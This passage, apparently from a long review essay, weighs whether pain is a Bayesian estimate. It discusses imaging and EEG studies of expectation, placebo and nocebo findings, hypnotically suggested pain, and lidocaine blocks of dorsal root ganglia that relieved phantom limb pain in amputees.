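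Horing and Büchel also looked for signed errors, which distinguish "worse than expected" from "milder than expected". A learner needs this information to know which way to correct a prediction. For pain, signed errors appeared only in the dorsal posterior insula, the upper back part of the insula, where activity also followed pain ratings. For sound, they appeared elsewhere. The finding for pain is statistically modest. Activity seemed to change in both directions, but the test that required both changes didn't survive correction for the number of places examined. Signed errors also tend to accompany actual pain, because pain can only be worse than expected when it is fairly strong. Horing and Büchel therefore counted only the activity that the ratings couldn't explain.

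A signed error in this region would change the interpretation of the earlier result. In the table, warm heat produced no error. If it instead produces a negative error, warm heat after the 75% cue gives a prediction of 0.75 and an error of −0.75, which add up to 0. Painful heat after the same cue gives 0.75 plus 0.25, or 1. The sum equals the stimulus whatever the cue, so an area that computed both quantities and weighted them equally would appear in a scan to track only intensity. The fact that the posterior insula's response doesn't vary with the cue therefore doesn't prove that it makes no predictions, though it isn't evidence that it does. If a theory fits both areas that respond to the cue and areas that don't, it needs some other test that could show it to be wrong.

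Researchers also disagree about which parts of the insula handle expectations and errors. *Sensory-specific predictive models in the human anterior insula* compares two experiments that used pain and another unpleasant stimulus, both of which implicated the insula in these functions. Fazeli and Büchel found that a middle and upper-front portion combined expectations with incoming signals, while a lower-front portion signalled large mismatches between them. Sharvit and colleagues used mismatches too small for people to notice, and found that the middle of the insula helped cues influence ratings, while the very front seemed to limit that influence.

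### Which comes first

A prediction should come before the error it gives rise to. fMRI is too slow to show this order, because the blood response takes several seconds and Geuter's cue appeared only 0.3 seconds before the heat. EEG can follow changes within a fraction of a second. In *The temporal and spectral characteristics of expectations and prediction errors*, Strube, Rose and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from 29 men, who saw a coloured triangle with a number in it before receiving heat or seeing an unpleasant picture. The colour indicated which of the two would follow, correctly on 70% of trials, and the number indicated which of three intensities it would have, correctly on 60%.

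The researchers expected predictions to appear in slower brain rhythms and errors in faster ones. Connections that carry signals up the cortical hierarchy start mainly in the upper layers of the cortex, while those that carry signals down start mainly in the deep layers. Earlier work had linked upward signals to fast rhythms and downward signals to slow ones. The recordings fit this pattern. The expected intensity of the heat was associated with activity in the alpha-to-beta range (roughly 8 to 30 cycles per second), and the size of the error with later activity in the gamma range (above 30).

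Larger prediction errors went with less gamma activity in this experiment, although in vision and hearing they usually increase it. Strube and colleagues note that gamma activity also rises for correct predictions in tasks that involve matching words or remembering items. This may be the right comparison, but it means that the gamma response in their experiment looks more like a signal of a match than of a mismatch. The basic version of predictive coding, in which neurons fire more when a prediction fails, predicts the opposite.

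A later EEG experiment, *Temporal predictions shape somatosensory perception*, studied expectations about when a stimulus would arrive rather than how strong it would be. Expectations again appeared in the alpha-to-beta range and prediction errors at higher frequencies, from beta to gamma. But expecting a longer wait increased alpha-to-beta power during heat and decreased it during cold. To infer a person's expectations from an EEG recording, researchers would therefore need to know what sort of stimulus the person was feeling.

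### Precision and the periaqueductal grey

Bayesian accounts also require something in the nervous system to represent precision. Grahl, Onat and Büchel (2018), in *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia*, looked for it in the midbrain area where the best-known descending pathway starts. They told 62 men that weak electrical stimulation of the arm would relieve the pain of a hot probe. The stimulation was a sham, and, as is usual in placebo conditioning, they secretly lowered the heat during it so that it seemed to work. For half the men, the lowered heat was the same every time, set to produce a pain rating of 30 out of 100. For the other half, it varied from trial to trial around the same average. Without the sham, the heat was always set to produce a rating of 70. In the test that followed, everyone received heat set to produce a rating of 50, with and without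 the sham.

The placebo effect was 7.0 points for men whose relief had been consistent and 1.2 points for men whose relief had varied. The formula predicts this kind of difference, and we can roughly check its size. In the group whose treated heat never changed, individual ratings of it had an SD of 13.6, which is a rough measure of the noise in the pain signal. In the other group the SD was 22.5. If we use these as the SDs of the two expectations, and 13.6 as the SD of the signal, the formula gives placebo effects of 10 and 5.4 points. Both are higher than the observed effects, but the gap between them is about right, and the variation between people was large enough to be consistent with either figure.

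However, the comparison covers only 49 of the 62 men. Grahl and colleagues selected these 49 because their ratings during training were suitably steady or variable for their group. People who rate steadily may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the two groups were no longer strictly random.

An analysis of all 62 men avoids this selection. Each extra 10 points in the SD of a man's ratings during treatment was associated with a placebo effect about 9 points smaller, after allowing for how variable his other ratings were. The average of his ratings during treatment had no relation to the placebo effect. The formula predicts one, but everyone had trained with the same average level of heat, which left little variation to detect. Grahl and colleagues also compared the Bayesian model with one in which the training had no influence. The Bayesian model did better in 31 men and worse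 in seven, and the data didn't clearly favour either model in the remaining 24. This is a weak test of the Bayesian model, since any theory of conditioning would also beat a model in which conditioning does nothing.

During scanning, activity in the periaqueductal grey was higher in men whose expectation of relief was less precise relative to the incoming signal. This activity had a fairly strong correlation of −0.46 with the relative weight of the expectation. A similar pattern in the medulla, the next relay on the pathway down to the spinal cord, was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The measure of relative weight leaves out average pain, so differences in how much the heat hurt don't explain the result.

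Men with vaguer expectations had more activity in the periaqueductal grey, but this correlation between people doesn't show that activity changes within one man as his expectation becomes vaguer. It therefore doesn't establish that the area sets precision, as Büchel and colleagues had suggested the opioid system does between the midbrain and the spinal cord. The result also fits poorly with other studies that Grahl and colleagues cite, in which more activity in the area was associated with more placebo relief. Here it was associated with the condition that produced less. Grahl and colleagues suggest that the area is more active when an outcome is hard to predict, and they describe the link with opioids as speculation because they gave no drug.

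The periaqueductal grey's small size adds to the difficulty. It consists of columns with different functions, and the cluster of activity that Grahl and colleagues found was only eight 2-millimetre cubes. *Stimulus-independent and stimulus-dependent neural networks underpin placebo analgesia responsiveness in humans* explains that researchers long assumed placebos worked through the ventrolateral column, because stimulating it relieves pain through opioids. A study with a more powerful scanner pointed instead to the lateral column, whose pain relief doesn't depend on opioids. If that is right, part of the placebo effect works through a different pathway from the one the naloxone experiments suggested.

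### Expectation in the spinal cord

The dorsal horn is the first relay for nociceptive signals, so a change there would mean that an expectation alters the signal before it reaches the brain. Geuter and Büchel reported such a change in 2013 after scanning the spinal cords of 20 healthy volunteers during a nocebo experiment, according to *Pain Anticipation and Nocebo-Related Responses* (Amanzio and Palermo, 2019). Painful stimulation produced strong activity in the cord segments that serve the stimulated skin. Activity in the dorsal horn on the stimulated side was higher in the nocebo condition than in the control condition.

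Like the drug results, this is good evidence that nocebo effects change more than the pain ratings people give. The warning might have raised activity in the dorsal horn by making people tense, but that would still be an effect on their bodies.

A change in the cord also complicates the weighted average, which treats the expectation and the signal as separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example, an equally weighted expectation of 70 and signal of 50 gave a pain of 60. If the expectation has already raised the signal to 55 in the cord, and the brain then averages 55 with 70, the pain comes out at 62.5 because the expectation has been counted twice. Predictive coding can avoid this. If the cord sends up only the difference from the prediction, the higher levels can take the prediction into account when they interpret that difference. Simple amplification in the cord doesn't include this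 correction.

But the spinal result doesn't show that the cord sends prediction errors to the brain. Someone who expects relief and a pain of 30 but receives a signal of 50 has an error of 20, while someone who correctly expects 50 has an error of 0. So if the dorsal horn passed on only errors, a placebo should make it more active. Yet Zamfira and colleagues, who favour predictive processing, write that placebo treatments engage the descending pathway and reduce the transmission of nociceptive signals. They can explain this by adding that a strong expectation of relief makes the nervous system give errors less weight. That may be true, but a recording would look the same if the cord were simply amplifying the incoming signal less.

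### A pain signature that the cues didn't move

If expectation changes the signal at its first relay, the change should also appear further along. Researchers can look for it with the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of activity across many brain regions that Wager and colleagues published in 2013. Comparing a new scan with this pattern gives a single number, which closely tracks people's ratings of painful heat and is more specific to pain than activity in any one region.

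Geuter and colleagues calculated this number for their volunteers. It was much higher for painful heat than for warm heat, but the cues had no significant effect on it. The data were about 50 times as probable under the intensity model as under predictive coding. In another comparison, the number was slightly higher for unexpected pain than for expected pain, the opposite of what would happen if expecting pain increased it.

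Placebo research suggests the same. *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes, but not nociceptive pain* states its conclusion in its title, but its results for pressure pain are odder than the title suggests. The researchers used pressure pain to test whether the effect of a placebo would transfer to a different type of pain. With pressure pain, the treatment *increased* activity in most of the regions they had selected in advance as related to nociception, including the dorsal posterior insula and parts of the thalamus. They found strong evidence of no effect in the periaqueductal grey. The increases depended partly on how the researchers set up the statistical model, and they call the finding surprising.

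These results are strong evidence against the idea that placebos work mainly by reducing the nociceptive signal. If they did, the brain areas that receive the signal should have been less active. The results are also hard to reconcile with the strong thesis. If pain is the posterior estimate, and expectation changes that estimate, then expectation should also change measures of pain in the brain.

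A defender of the strong thesis could first reply that the signature measures how pain varies with heat, which is not quite the same as pain itself. An index can follow ratings closely when the temperature changes and still miss a change that comes from expectation, just as a wall thermometer tracks how warm people feel until they put on coats. The estimate would then be somewhere else, perhaps in the systems for emotion and thought that the placebo did affect. This is a fair point, but a defender who makes it can no longer use the signature as evidence for the theory and still has to say where the estimate is.

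The other reply is that a placebo may raise activity by creating a prediction error, because the person expects relief and then feels firm pressure. This fits the pressure results rather well. But if activity in the same regions had fallen, many predictive-processing theorists would have attributed the fall to a strong prediction of relief. Neither result can support their account unless they say beforehand which effect will be larger.

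It is also unclear how to reconcile an unchanged signature with increased spinal cord activity. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different methods and nocebo and placebo effects may work differently. A study that recorded spinal cord activity, the signature and pain ratings in the same people on the same trials could show whether an increase in cord activity affects the signature and the ratings.

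### Expectations built from concepts

The hippocampus, which lies outside the usual pain regions, is important for memory and for applying what one has learned to new cases. The preprint *Hippocampus mediates conceptual generalization of pain modulation* (Sutterlin-Guindon, Wager and Koban, 2026) examined its role in expectations about pain. Thirty-six people learned that a cartoon animal usually came before stronger heat and a cartoon vehicle before milder heat, or the other way round. They then saw new drawings, photographs and written words from the two categories, each followed by the same medium heat. Someone who had learned to expect stronger heat after a cartoon dog might now read the word "horse". The new cues had never come before any heat, and a word looks nothing like a cartoon, so any effect had to come from the category.

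The cue's category had no significant effect on pain across the whole group, but the effect was larger in people who had clearly learned during training which cue meant more pain. This finding is also tentative, because the published confidence interval for the relationship just includes zero, although the p-value is 0.03. The left hippocampus was more active during heat that followed a cue from the high-pain category, and higher activity there went with higher pain ratings. That link was stronger in people who had learned the cues explicitly. The amygdala and part of the insula also responded more after high-pain categories, but their activity didn't account for the effect on ratings.

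This is a plausible Bayesian account of where some priors come from. People can't have learned separately how painful every situation will be, so the generative model has to include categories. But the result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the brain learns its priors unconsciously. Amanzio and Palermo describe an experiment in which cues that people weren't aware of still produced nocebo effects and activated the thalamus, amygdala and hippocampus. Perhaps people can learn about a particular cue unconsciously but have to understand the rule before they can extend that learning to a whole category.

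### What a recording can reveal about a prior

Researchers in these studies inferred expectations indirectly. Geuter and colleagues used the probability on the cue, Grahl and colleagues used ratings during training, and Horing and Büchel used what people said would happen next. Zamfira and colleagues call priors, precision and prediction errors latent constructs, which researchers must infer from other data using a model. Mancini and colleagues relied most on a model. In their experiment on sequences of shocks, they calculated what an ideal Bayesian learner would predict at each moment, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with that prediction. Zamfira and colleagues report that Mancini's team found such activity in sensory and motor areas, and that activity in the parietal cortex followed the learner's uncertainty. A match of this kind shows that the brain contains information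 about what is likely to happen, but not that it uses this information to produce the pain.

The theory is also more fine-grained than the measurements. Predictive coding requires separate groups of neurons for predictions and errors within the same patch of cortex. Each voxel (a small cube) in an fMRI image contains a very large number of neurons, so its signal combines both groups, and researchers need a model to separate them. If the two groups occupy different layers of the cortex, as Strube and colleagues assume, recordings that distinguish the layers could test the theory without relying on this combined signal. EEG is fast enough for this but lacks the spatial detail.

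Many of the studies are also small. Amanzio and Palermo found only eight suitable fMRI studies of nocebo responses up to the end of 2018, each with 13 to 40 people. In one of them, conditioning clearly changed brain activity during pain but didn't change the pain ratings, so a difference in a scan doesn't guarantee a difference in what the person feels.

The same caution applies to activity that occurs before any pain. A meta-analysis that Amanzio and Palermo summarise found that waiting for a painful stimulus activates the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, both of which are also active during pain. People who are waiting are usually apprehensive but not in pain, so activity in these regions is not enough for pain.

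## Reports of pain with no harmful stimulus

People sometimes report pain when nothing is harming their body. The estimate and amplifier views of pain differ most on these cases, but the reports are hard to interpret because "pain without a stimulus" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim about these cases is that there was no harmful stimulus. A stronger claim is that the nociceptors were also inactive and sent no signal to the spinal cord. The strongest is that the central nociceptive pathways, from the dorsal horn to the thalamus and cortex, were inactive too. Each claim can be true when the next is false. For example, an irritated nerve can keep firing when nothing is touching the skin, and the brain might excite the dorsal horn through the descending pathways while the nociceptors are inactive.

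To support the strong thesis, a case has to show that someone felt pain while their nociceptors were inactive. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner think pain always requires nociception, but they can accept that people feel pain without a harmful stimulus, because something else may have activated the nociceptors. The case doesn't have to show that the central pathways were inactive too, because if the brain estimates threat, the regions that normally process nociceptive signals may well help to do it.

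Tabor and colleagues cite several of these cases as evidence that cues can evoke pain without a noxious stimulus. Other writers have made stronger claims.

### Headaches from a machine that did nothing

In *Situational and psychophysiological factors in psychologically induced pain* (1991), Bayer, Baer and Early connected healthy volunteers to an electrical stimulator that delivered no current, and told them its current could cause a headache. Half of those given this warning reported pain. Their pain ratings rose as the experimenters turned up the machine.

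A quarter of the people who weren't connected to the machine also reported pain when the experimenters asked. So belief in the false current could explain the pain of at most about another quarter of the volunteers, and only if the two groups differed in nothing but that belief. A better control group would have worn the same electrodes and known that the machine was off, because the electrodes themselves might have been uncomfortable.

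Deliberate lying probably wasn't the main cause. Bayer and colleagues used a procedure designed to discourage lying in one group and gave another group a real pain beforehand for comparison. Both groups reported pain about as often and as intensely as the other volunteers. But people can be honestly mistaken about whether a faint sensation counts as pain. Volunteers who reported pain had fewer sweating responses to warning tones before a reaction-time task, which Bayer and colleagues interpret as a sign of less attention to the tones. If they were paying attention to their heads instead, they would have been more likely to notice an ache that was already there.

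The warning might also have caused a real ache by making the volunteers anxious. Anxious people tense the muscles of the jaw, neck and scalp, and tense muscles can hurt. In a similar experiment, *Anxiety in experimentally induced somatoform symptoms* (1993), some volunteers rated only pain, while others also rated their anxiety or their hunger. The three groups reported similar pain, and among those who rated both pain and anxiety, the two rose together. If muscle tension caused the pain, the false warning would have led to a real nociceptive signal, much as Ongaro and Kaptchuk suggest that the brain may tense the stomach to produce the sensations it predicts. The sham stimulator result is therefore evidence of pain without a harmful external stimulus, but it does not show whether the nociceptors were active.

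Ciaramella, Paroli and Poli (2013), in *An Emerging Dimension in Psychosomatic Research*, tried a longer version on 86 chronic-pain patients at a hospital in Pisa. They attached an electrode above each eyebrow and told the patients to expect an undetectable current that was "safe but often painful". Over 20 minutes they pretended to increase the current in five steps, each time turning a handle, intensifying a sound and announcing the increase. The patients gave six ratings per step on a scale from 0 to 15, where 10 meant they would want an aspirin and 15 was unbearable.

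Describing the current as "undetectable" probably contributed to the reports of pain, because the patients could not treat the absence of a tingle as evidence that the machine was off. If the Bayesian account is right, fewer people should report pain when experimenters tell them that the current always causes a tingle first. This would be easy to test.

Of the 86 patients, 37 (43%) reported pain, and the ratings rose from step to step. Ciaramella and colleagues counted every patient who gave at least one rating above zero, so a single rating of 1 out of 30 was enough. The reported pain might therefore have been very mild. The paper gives the average ratings only in a graph.

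The experiment had no control group either. Church and colleagues use nocebo *response* for whatever symptoms people report after a suggestion, and nocebo *effect* for the part that the suggestion caused. The 43% is only a response by this standard, although their review lists the study as having found a significant effect. If a quarter of the patients would have reported pain anyway, as in Bayer's experiment, the suggestion accounts for about 18 percentage points. It may account for fewer, because all of these patients had chronic pain and 16 had come to the clinic with headaches.

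The patients who reported pain differed from the others in ways that fit this suspicion. Their chronic pain was worse (8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0), and when they put a limb in icy water, it began to hurt after 15 seconds rather than 27. Ratings also rose more in patients who tended to notice bodily sensations and worry about them. Some patients may have felt an ordinary ache or the pressure of the electrodes and taken it for the current. Expectation would then have changed how they interpreted an existing signal, which the weak thesis allows.

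### Pain under hypnosis

Background aches are a less likely explanation for pain in the hand, which most people don't expect to hurt while they lie still. Derbyshire and others published an experiment of this kind in 2004. *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, a page on the Hypnosis and Suggestion website by Whalley, one of the experimenters, describes how the team selected highly hypnotisable people who could hallucinate pain and attached a heat probe to each person's hand. In one condition, the probe became painfully hot. In another, the hypnotised participants expected the same heat but the probe stayed off, and they reported pain of varying strength. In a third, they only imagined the pain.

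Real and suggested pain both activated the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate cortex and prefrontal cortex, while imagined pain activated these areas only slightly. HospiMedica's *Brain can generate pain without stimulus* quotes Derbyshire as calling this "direct evidence of the brain generating pain" without "any actual noxious input". "Noxious input" covers both harmful heat and nociceptive signals from the hand. The probe was switched off, so it delivered no harmful heat, but the experimenters would have had to record from the nerves of the hand to rule out a nociceptive signal. The scans are also evidence that the central pathways were active, because the thalamus and insula help process nociceptive signals.

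*Approaching Pain's Layers through Hypnosis*, in The Scientist, reports that the scans showed activity in the primary somatosensory cortex only during the suggested pain. This is odd, because real heat on the hand should activate it at least as much. The missing response to real heat may be due to chance or to the researchers' statistical threshold, but the same could then be true of the response to suggested pain.

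In *Brain correlates of subjective reality of physically and psychologically induced pain*, Raij, Numminen and colleagues (2005) compared hypnotically suggested pain with pain from laser pulses in 14 people. According to a summary by Conquer Chiari, a patient charity, the researchers chose these 14 from 103 volunteers because they were hypnotisable and responded to suggestions of pain. Both kinds of pain activated the brain's pain circuitry, but the laser activated its sensory parts more strongly. The participants also rated the suggested pain as less real than the laser pain.

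This is awkward for the simplest version of the strong thesis. If pain is just the posterior estimate, an estimate that comes mostly from expectation should feel the same as an equal one that comes mostly from the nerves. A defender can reply that the brain also estimates where its information came from. Similarly, Raij and colleagues think that real and suggested pain may differ only in the amount of sensory detail, so the brain needs to keep track of the source, perhaps in the medial prefrontal cortex. In their experiment, suggested pain seemed more real to people with more activity there and in the neighbouring front part of the cingulate cortex. But *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience*, a review, reports that activity in much the same part of the cingulate fell during suggested pain in Derbyshire's experiment, and links this region to monitoring internal sensory information.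 Both results may be correct, but together they make it hard to say what this region contributes.

Later research has weakened the comparison with imagined pain, which was meant to show that hypnotised people aren't merely picturing pain. Fairhurst, Fairhurst and colleagues (2012), in *An fMRI Study Exploring the Overlap and Differences between Neural Representations*, asked 15 unhypnotised volunteers to recall heat they had just felt. Recalling it activated most of the classic pain regions, except the posterior insula on the side opposite the stimulus. Sun, Petre and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, scanned nine people for more than seven hours each while they felt or imagined pain at eight places on the body. Imagining pain activated even the dorsal posterior insula, where Horing and Büchel found activity that tracked pain ratings.

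So activity in these regions doesn't prove that a person under hypnosis was in pain. Sun and colleagues found that real pain produced patterns of activity that depended on the pain's location, and that imagined pain didn't reliably reproduce them. Looking for these patterns during suggested pain could be a better test. If a suggestion of heat on the hand produced the pattern for hand pain, hypnotised people would be doing something that ordinary imagination apparently can't.

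### Pain from the sight of a touch

Tabor and colleagues also cite an experiment by Acerra and Moseley (2005) on patients with a painful limb. The patients watched a mirror image of their healthy limb, which appeared to be where the painful one was. Touching the healthy limb made it look as though the painful one were being touched, and patients felt pain in the painful limb.

This case has an advantage over the sham stimulator because the cue is what the patients see rather than a warning from the experimenter. It also fits the Bayesian account well, since someone whose limb usually hurts when touched has learned a precise expectation of pain, and the mirror provides what looks like good evidence of a touch.

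However, the painful limb was already abnormal. Its nociceptors may have been firing before the experiment began, and its dorsal horn neurons may have been unusually excitable. The patients were also being touched on the other side of the body, and the two sides of the spinal cord are connected. Nothing harmful touched the painful limb, so the experiment supports only the weakest of the three claims.

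Tabor and colleagues also mention an experiment that suggests how sight might affect the nerves. Moseley, Parsons and Spence (2008) studied people whose hands hurt and swelled when they moved them. When the experimenters made the hand look swollen, the same movements caused more pain and more actual swelling. If the sight of a hand can make it swell, it may also make its nociceptors fire. A cue could then cause pain through signals from the body, and showing that nothing had touched the limb wouldn't rule this out.

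### Unexplained shocks and a nail in a boot

Wearable devices let researchers look for unprompted pain outside the laboratory. Blandhol, Tiseth and Ellingsen (2026), in *An Ecologically Valid Experimental Model for Repeated Evoked Pain*, gave ten pain-free people a watch that delivered seven shocks in one day, at times the wearers didn't know. The researchers set the shocks to a pain level of about 4 out of 10. In an interview afterwards, one person mentioned sometimes feeling shocks outside the scheduled times.

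Blandhol and colleagues think this could have been a mild hallucination caused by expectation or attention. But they couldn't confirm when the watch delivered a shock, and it repeated any shock that the wearer didn't turn off within 120 seconds. Participants failed to notice six of the 70 scheduled shocks, so the person may well have missed one and then felt the repeat. The remark therefore doesn't establish that there was no harmful stimulus. We also don't know whether these extra shocks hurt, because participants rated only the scheduled ones. Blandhol and colleagues suggest a more useful experiment, which would repeatedly pair a cue with real shocks and test whether people begin to feel something after the cue alone. It would need a device that records every shock.

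The best-known case of pain without injury comes from a short note in the *BMJ* in 1995. A builder had jumped onto a nail, which went through his boot, and even the smallest movement of the nail was painful. Hospital staff sedated him, pulled out the nail and removed the boot. They found that the nail had passed between his toes without injuring his foot.

People who retell the story often say the builder was in agony. They also tend to add that his brain created the pain because he saw the nail, which may be true, but finding his foot uninjured isn't enough to show it. A nail wedged between two toes in a tight boot could press hard enough to activate nociceptors without injuring the skin, and would press harder when anyone moved it. Nobody measured the nerve activity in his foot, so we can't be sure there was no harmful stimulus. Doctors are also more likely to write about a surprising patient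 than an ordinary one, so the story doesn't show how often people in his position feel pain. It illustrates the theory well for someone who already has other reasons to accept it, but it is very weak evidence that the theory is true.

### How far the cases support one another

The stronger cases are more persuasive together than any one is alone, because they have different weaknesses. Ordinary aches might explain reports of pain from a sham stimulator on the head, but they don't explain reports of burning pain under a cold probe well. Participants who have just heard a hypnotic suggestion know what the experimenter wants them to feel, but a patient looking into a mirror may not. At least some of these people probably did feel pain.

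Small, selected samples are less of a problem here than in most of psychology, because a single convincing case of pain without a nociceptive signal would be enough to support the strong thesis. The Bayesian account also implies that people who feel such pain should be unusual, because their expectation has to outweigh the absence of that signal. But people chosen for their suggestibility may be especially willing to go along with the experimenter. Results from healthy volunteers also may not generalize well to patients. In a later study, Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues concluded that suggestion changed patients' clinical pain through pain-related brain regions, but changed experimental pain in healthy people by engaging cognitive control.

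De Pascalis (2026), in *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia*, thinks response bias alone is unlikely to explain how hypnosis relieves pain. His review finds that suggestions of relief mainly affect the later EEG responses to a painful stimulus, which relate to evaluating it, and affect the early sensory responses less. If suggestions of pain work the same way, the pain may well arise in the brain without a new signal from the nerves. However, the later responses might also differ in a person who had only changed their mind about what to call painful.

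Drug studies provided some of the best evidence that people in placebo and nocebo experiments weren't just reporting what they thought was expected, but they have been less helpful for hypnosis. *Hypnosis and Suggestion* cites a 1975 experiment in which naloxone had no significant effect on hypnotic pain relief. For suggested pain, researchers could instead test whether proglumide, which blocked nocebo hyperalgesia in Benedetti's experiments, also reduces the pain people report from a sham stimulator.

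The strength of the reported pain won't show whether suggestion caused it. The formula predicts that suggested pain will be mild if the nerve is working, but a background ache would also be mild, and someone who felt nothing but wanted to be helpful might also report mild pain.

### Blocking the nerve

None of these researchers recorded from the nerves or blocked their signals. An experimenter could inject a local anaesthetic to block all the nerves that serve the hand, then give volunteers a convincing suggestion that a probe on the hand was becoming painfully hot. If they felt pain, no signal from the hand could have caused it. The hand suits this test better than the head, where several nerves overlap and ordinary aches are common.

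The theories predict different results. In the earlier calculation, an expectation of 70 gave a pain of 14 when a working nerve reported nothing, and 70 when the brain gave the missing signal no weight. If the brain treats a blocked nerve as missing, suggested pain should therefore get *worse* after the anaesthetic. If the brain treats the blocked nerve as a quiet one, the pain should stay about the same. And if suggested pain depends on a faint signal from the hand, the anaesthetic should abolish it. (Defenders of the Bayesian account would have to say beforehand which of the first two results they expect.)

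Volunteers would notice that the hand was numb and might conclude that nothing could hurt it, so the experimenters would have to tell them that the injection removes touch but leaves pain intact. The experimenters would also have to leave testing the block with real heat until the end, because a volunteer who had just felt nothing from a hot probe would no longer expect it to hurt. One comparison group would receive the same suggestion after an injection of salt water. Another would receive the anaesthetic and rate their pain without the suggestion, to show how often people report pain in a numb hand when they haven't been told to expect it.

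That leaves the possibility that volunteers report pain they don't feel. The experimenters could ask some people to fake a response to the suggestion, and test whether observers who don't know who is faking can tell them from the others. They could also let volunteers give up part of their payment to switch the probe off early. Someone who is only being polite has little reason to pay, though someone who is frightened but not in pain might.

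Even a clear result wouldn't show that the central pathways were inactive, because a nerve block leaves the spinal cord able to respond to signals from the brain. Scanning the cord at the same time could show whether the suggestion excited the dorsal horn. If it did, the brain would be using the spinal cord to produce pain that had no source in the hand. If the dorsal horn did not respond while the volunteer reported pain, the pain would probably have arisen within the brain.

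## Pain when the nerve supply is lost or never worked

Some people have permanently lost the nerve signals that an anaesthetic would block for an hour or two. Amputation removes the limb that sent these signals, and an injury that tears the arm's nerves out of the spinal cord disconnects the arm from the brain. Other people are born without a limb or with nociceptors that don't work. These people are the closest human counterparts to an emulated brain without pain inputs, although most can still feel pain in other parts of the body.

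Most amputees still feel the missing limb, which doctors call a phantom. Ronald Melzack writes in *Phantom Limbs*, published in Scientific American, that as many as 70% of amputees feel pain in the phantom. The pain often feels specific, like a cramp in the calf or fingers digging into the palm.

### An estimate that nobody can check

Tabor and colleagues explain phantom pain by comparing it with a broken wrist in a cast. The cast hides the wrist and restricts touch and movement, so the brain gets little new evidence about how well the bone is healing. Its estimate of threat then depends more on old information, such as how traumatic the accident was, and the pain may persist after the danger has passed. Once the cast is off, most people can look at the wrist, use it and find that it no longer needs protecting. An amputee has no limb to inspect or move, so nothing corrects a precise expectation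 of threat, and the phantom limb continues to hurt.

This account fits the fact that some phantom pains match earlier ones. In *Pain 'memories' in phantom limbs*, Katz and Melzack describe amputees who feel the same pain they had in the limb around the time they lost it. These patients insist that they are in real pain and aren't just remembering it.

But an amputee also knows that the foot is gone and so can't be in danger. Tabor and colleagues have to assume that this knowledge doesn't reach the brain's model of the body, or has little weight there. They also assume that the nerves have stopped supplying evidence about the limb, which is often false.

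### Why a cut nerve keeps firing

A sensory neuron's cell body lies in a dorsal root ganglion, a small swelling beside the spine. Amputating a foot cuts the neuron's long fibre far from the cell body, which stays connected to the spinal cord. Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, note that most of these neurons survive for decades and can still signal pain.

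Cut nerves can also fire when nothing stimulates them. Their ends grow into tangled lumps called neuromas, which produce impulses spontaneously and when someone taps the stump. These impulses were long the standard explanation of phantom pain, but numbing the neuromas often left the pain unchanged, so many researchers turned to changes in the brain instead. Vaso and colleagues suspected that the impulses were starting further up, in the ganglia, where an injection into the stump has no effect. They cite an earlier experiment in which numbing the neuromas stopped the burst of impulses after a tap but not the continuous firing in the nerve.

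### Numbing the ganglia

To test this, Vaso and colleagues injected the local anaesthetic lidocaine near the spines of 31 leg amputees, 16 in Albania and 15 in Israel. Some of the Albanian patients had more than one procedure.

| Where the lidocaine went | People | Effect on phantom pain |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal in the lower back | 11 | Gone in all 11 |
| Around one or two ganglia, full strength | 13 | Gone in 11, reduced by 60% and 90% in the others |
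| Around one or two ganglia, diluted | 15 | Gone in 10, reduced by 75–95% in four and by half in one |
| Main nerve of the leg | 2 | No change |
| Neuromas in the stump | 2 | No marked change |

One of the patients was a 57-year-old man who had lost his right foot to a land mine 11 years earlier. His phantom big toe felt tightly bound, and he rated the pain at 5 to 6 out of 10. The doctors put a needle beside a ganglion and told him they were about to inject, but injected nothing, and he felt no change. A secret injection of salt water also did nothing. Within two minutes of a secret injection of lidocaine, he volunteered that nearly all the tightness had gone.

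In another patient, who had lost both legs, a lidocaine injection on the right stopped pain only in the right phantom leg. A week later, an injection on the left stopped pain only in the left phantom leg. Lidocaine acting through the bloodstream should have relieved both sides. A general expectation of relief can't easily explain this result either.

The diluted lidocaine injections stop neurons in the ganglion from starting impulses but let impulses from further down the nerve pass through. The patients' stumps didn't go numb, and they could walk on their artificial legs moments later. So the relief probably came from blocking impulses that started in the ganglion.

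Vaso and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a proper placebo-controlled trial. No patients received only sham injections, and the doctors knew what they were injecting. But the sham injections make an ordinary placebo effect unlikely, at least in the Albanian patients who received them. The relief after lidocaine was also far larger than the placebo effects in most laboratory experiments.

Anaesthetic has even relieved pain that doctors attribute to the brain. Some people develop pain in an uninjured limb after a stroke, and one theory is that the damaged brain generates it without input from the limb's nerves. Haroutounian, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *How central is central poststroke pain*, used lidocaine to block the nerves of the painful limb in eight such patients. Within 30 minutes the pain had gone in seven and fallen by more than half in the eighth. The median pain rating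 dropped from 6.5 to 0. The researchers conclude that sensitised neurons in the brain were probably misinterpreting signals from the limb rather than producing the pain on their own.

Everyone in this small study knew they were getting a real treatment, so the study needs repeating with a control group. DecenTrialz's *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain* describes a double-blind trial that compares two anaesthetics with saline, and TrialX lists a planned size of 36 patients. Blinding will be difficult because patients can tell whether a limb has gone numb.

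### What a block does to an inference

These results seem to count against the idea that phantom pain is an estimate, but a defender can reply that a block changes the evidence on which the estimate rests. If a ganglion is firing as though the foot were being crushed, the brain may reasonably conclude that the foot is in danger, and it should revise that conclusion when the firing stops.

The earlier calculation partly supports this reply. In it, an expectation of pain produced little or no pain when the brain treated the nerve as quiet, but had its full effect when the brain treated the nerve as missing. Vaso's Albanian patients started with an average pain of about 7 out of 10, and the injections reduced it to zero in most of them, so their brains apparently treated the numbed nerve as quiet.

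This preserves the formula but undermines the explanation of phantom pain that Tabor and colleagues built on it. They say the pain persists because the brain gets too little evidence to correct an old estimate. A block leaves the brain with even less input from the limb, yet the pain disappears within minutes. So the old estimate was easy to correct, and the nerve's firing had probably kept it going.

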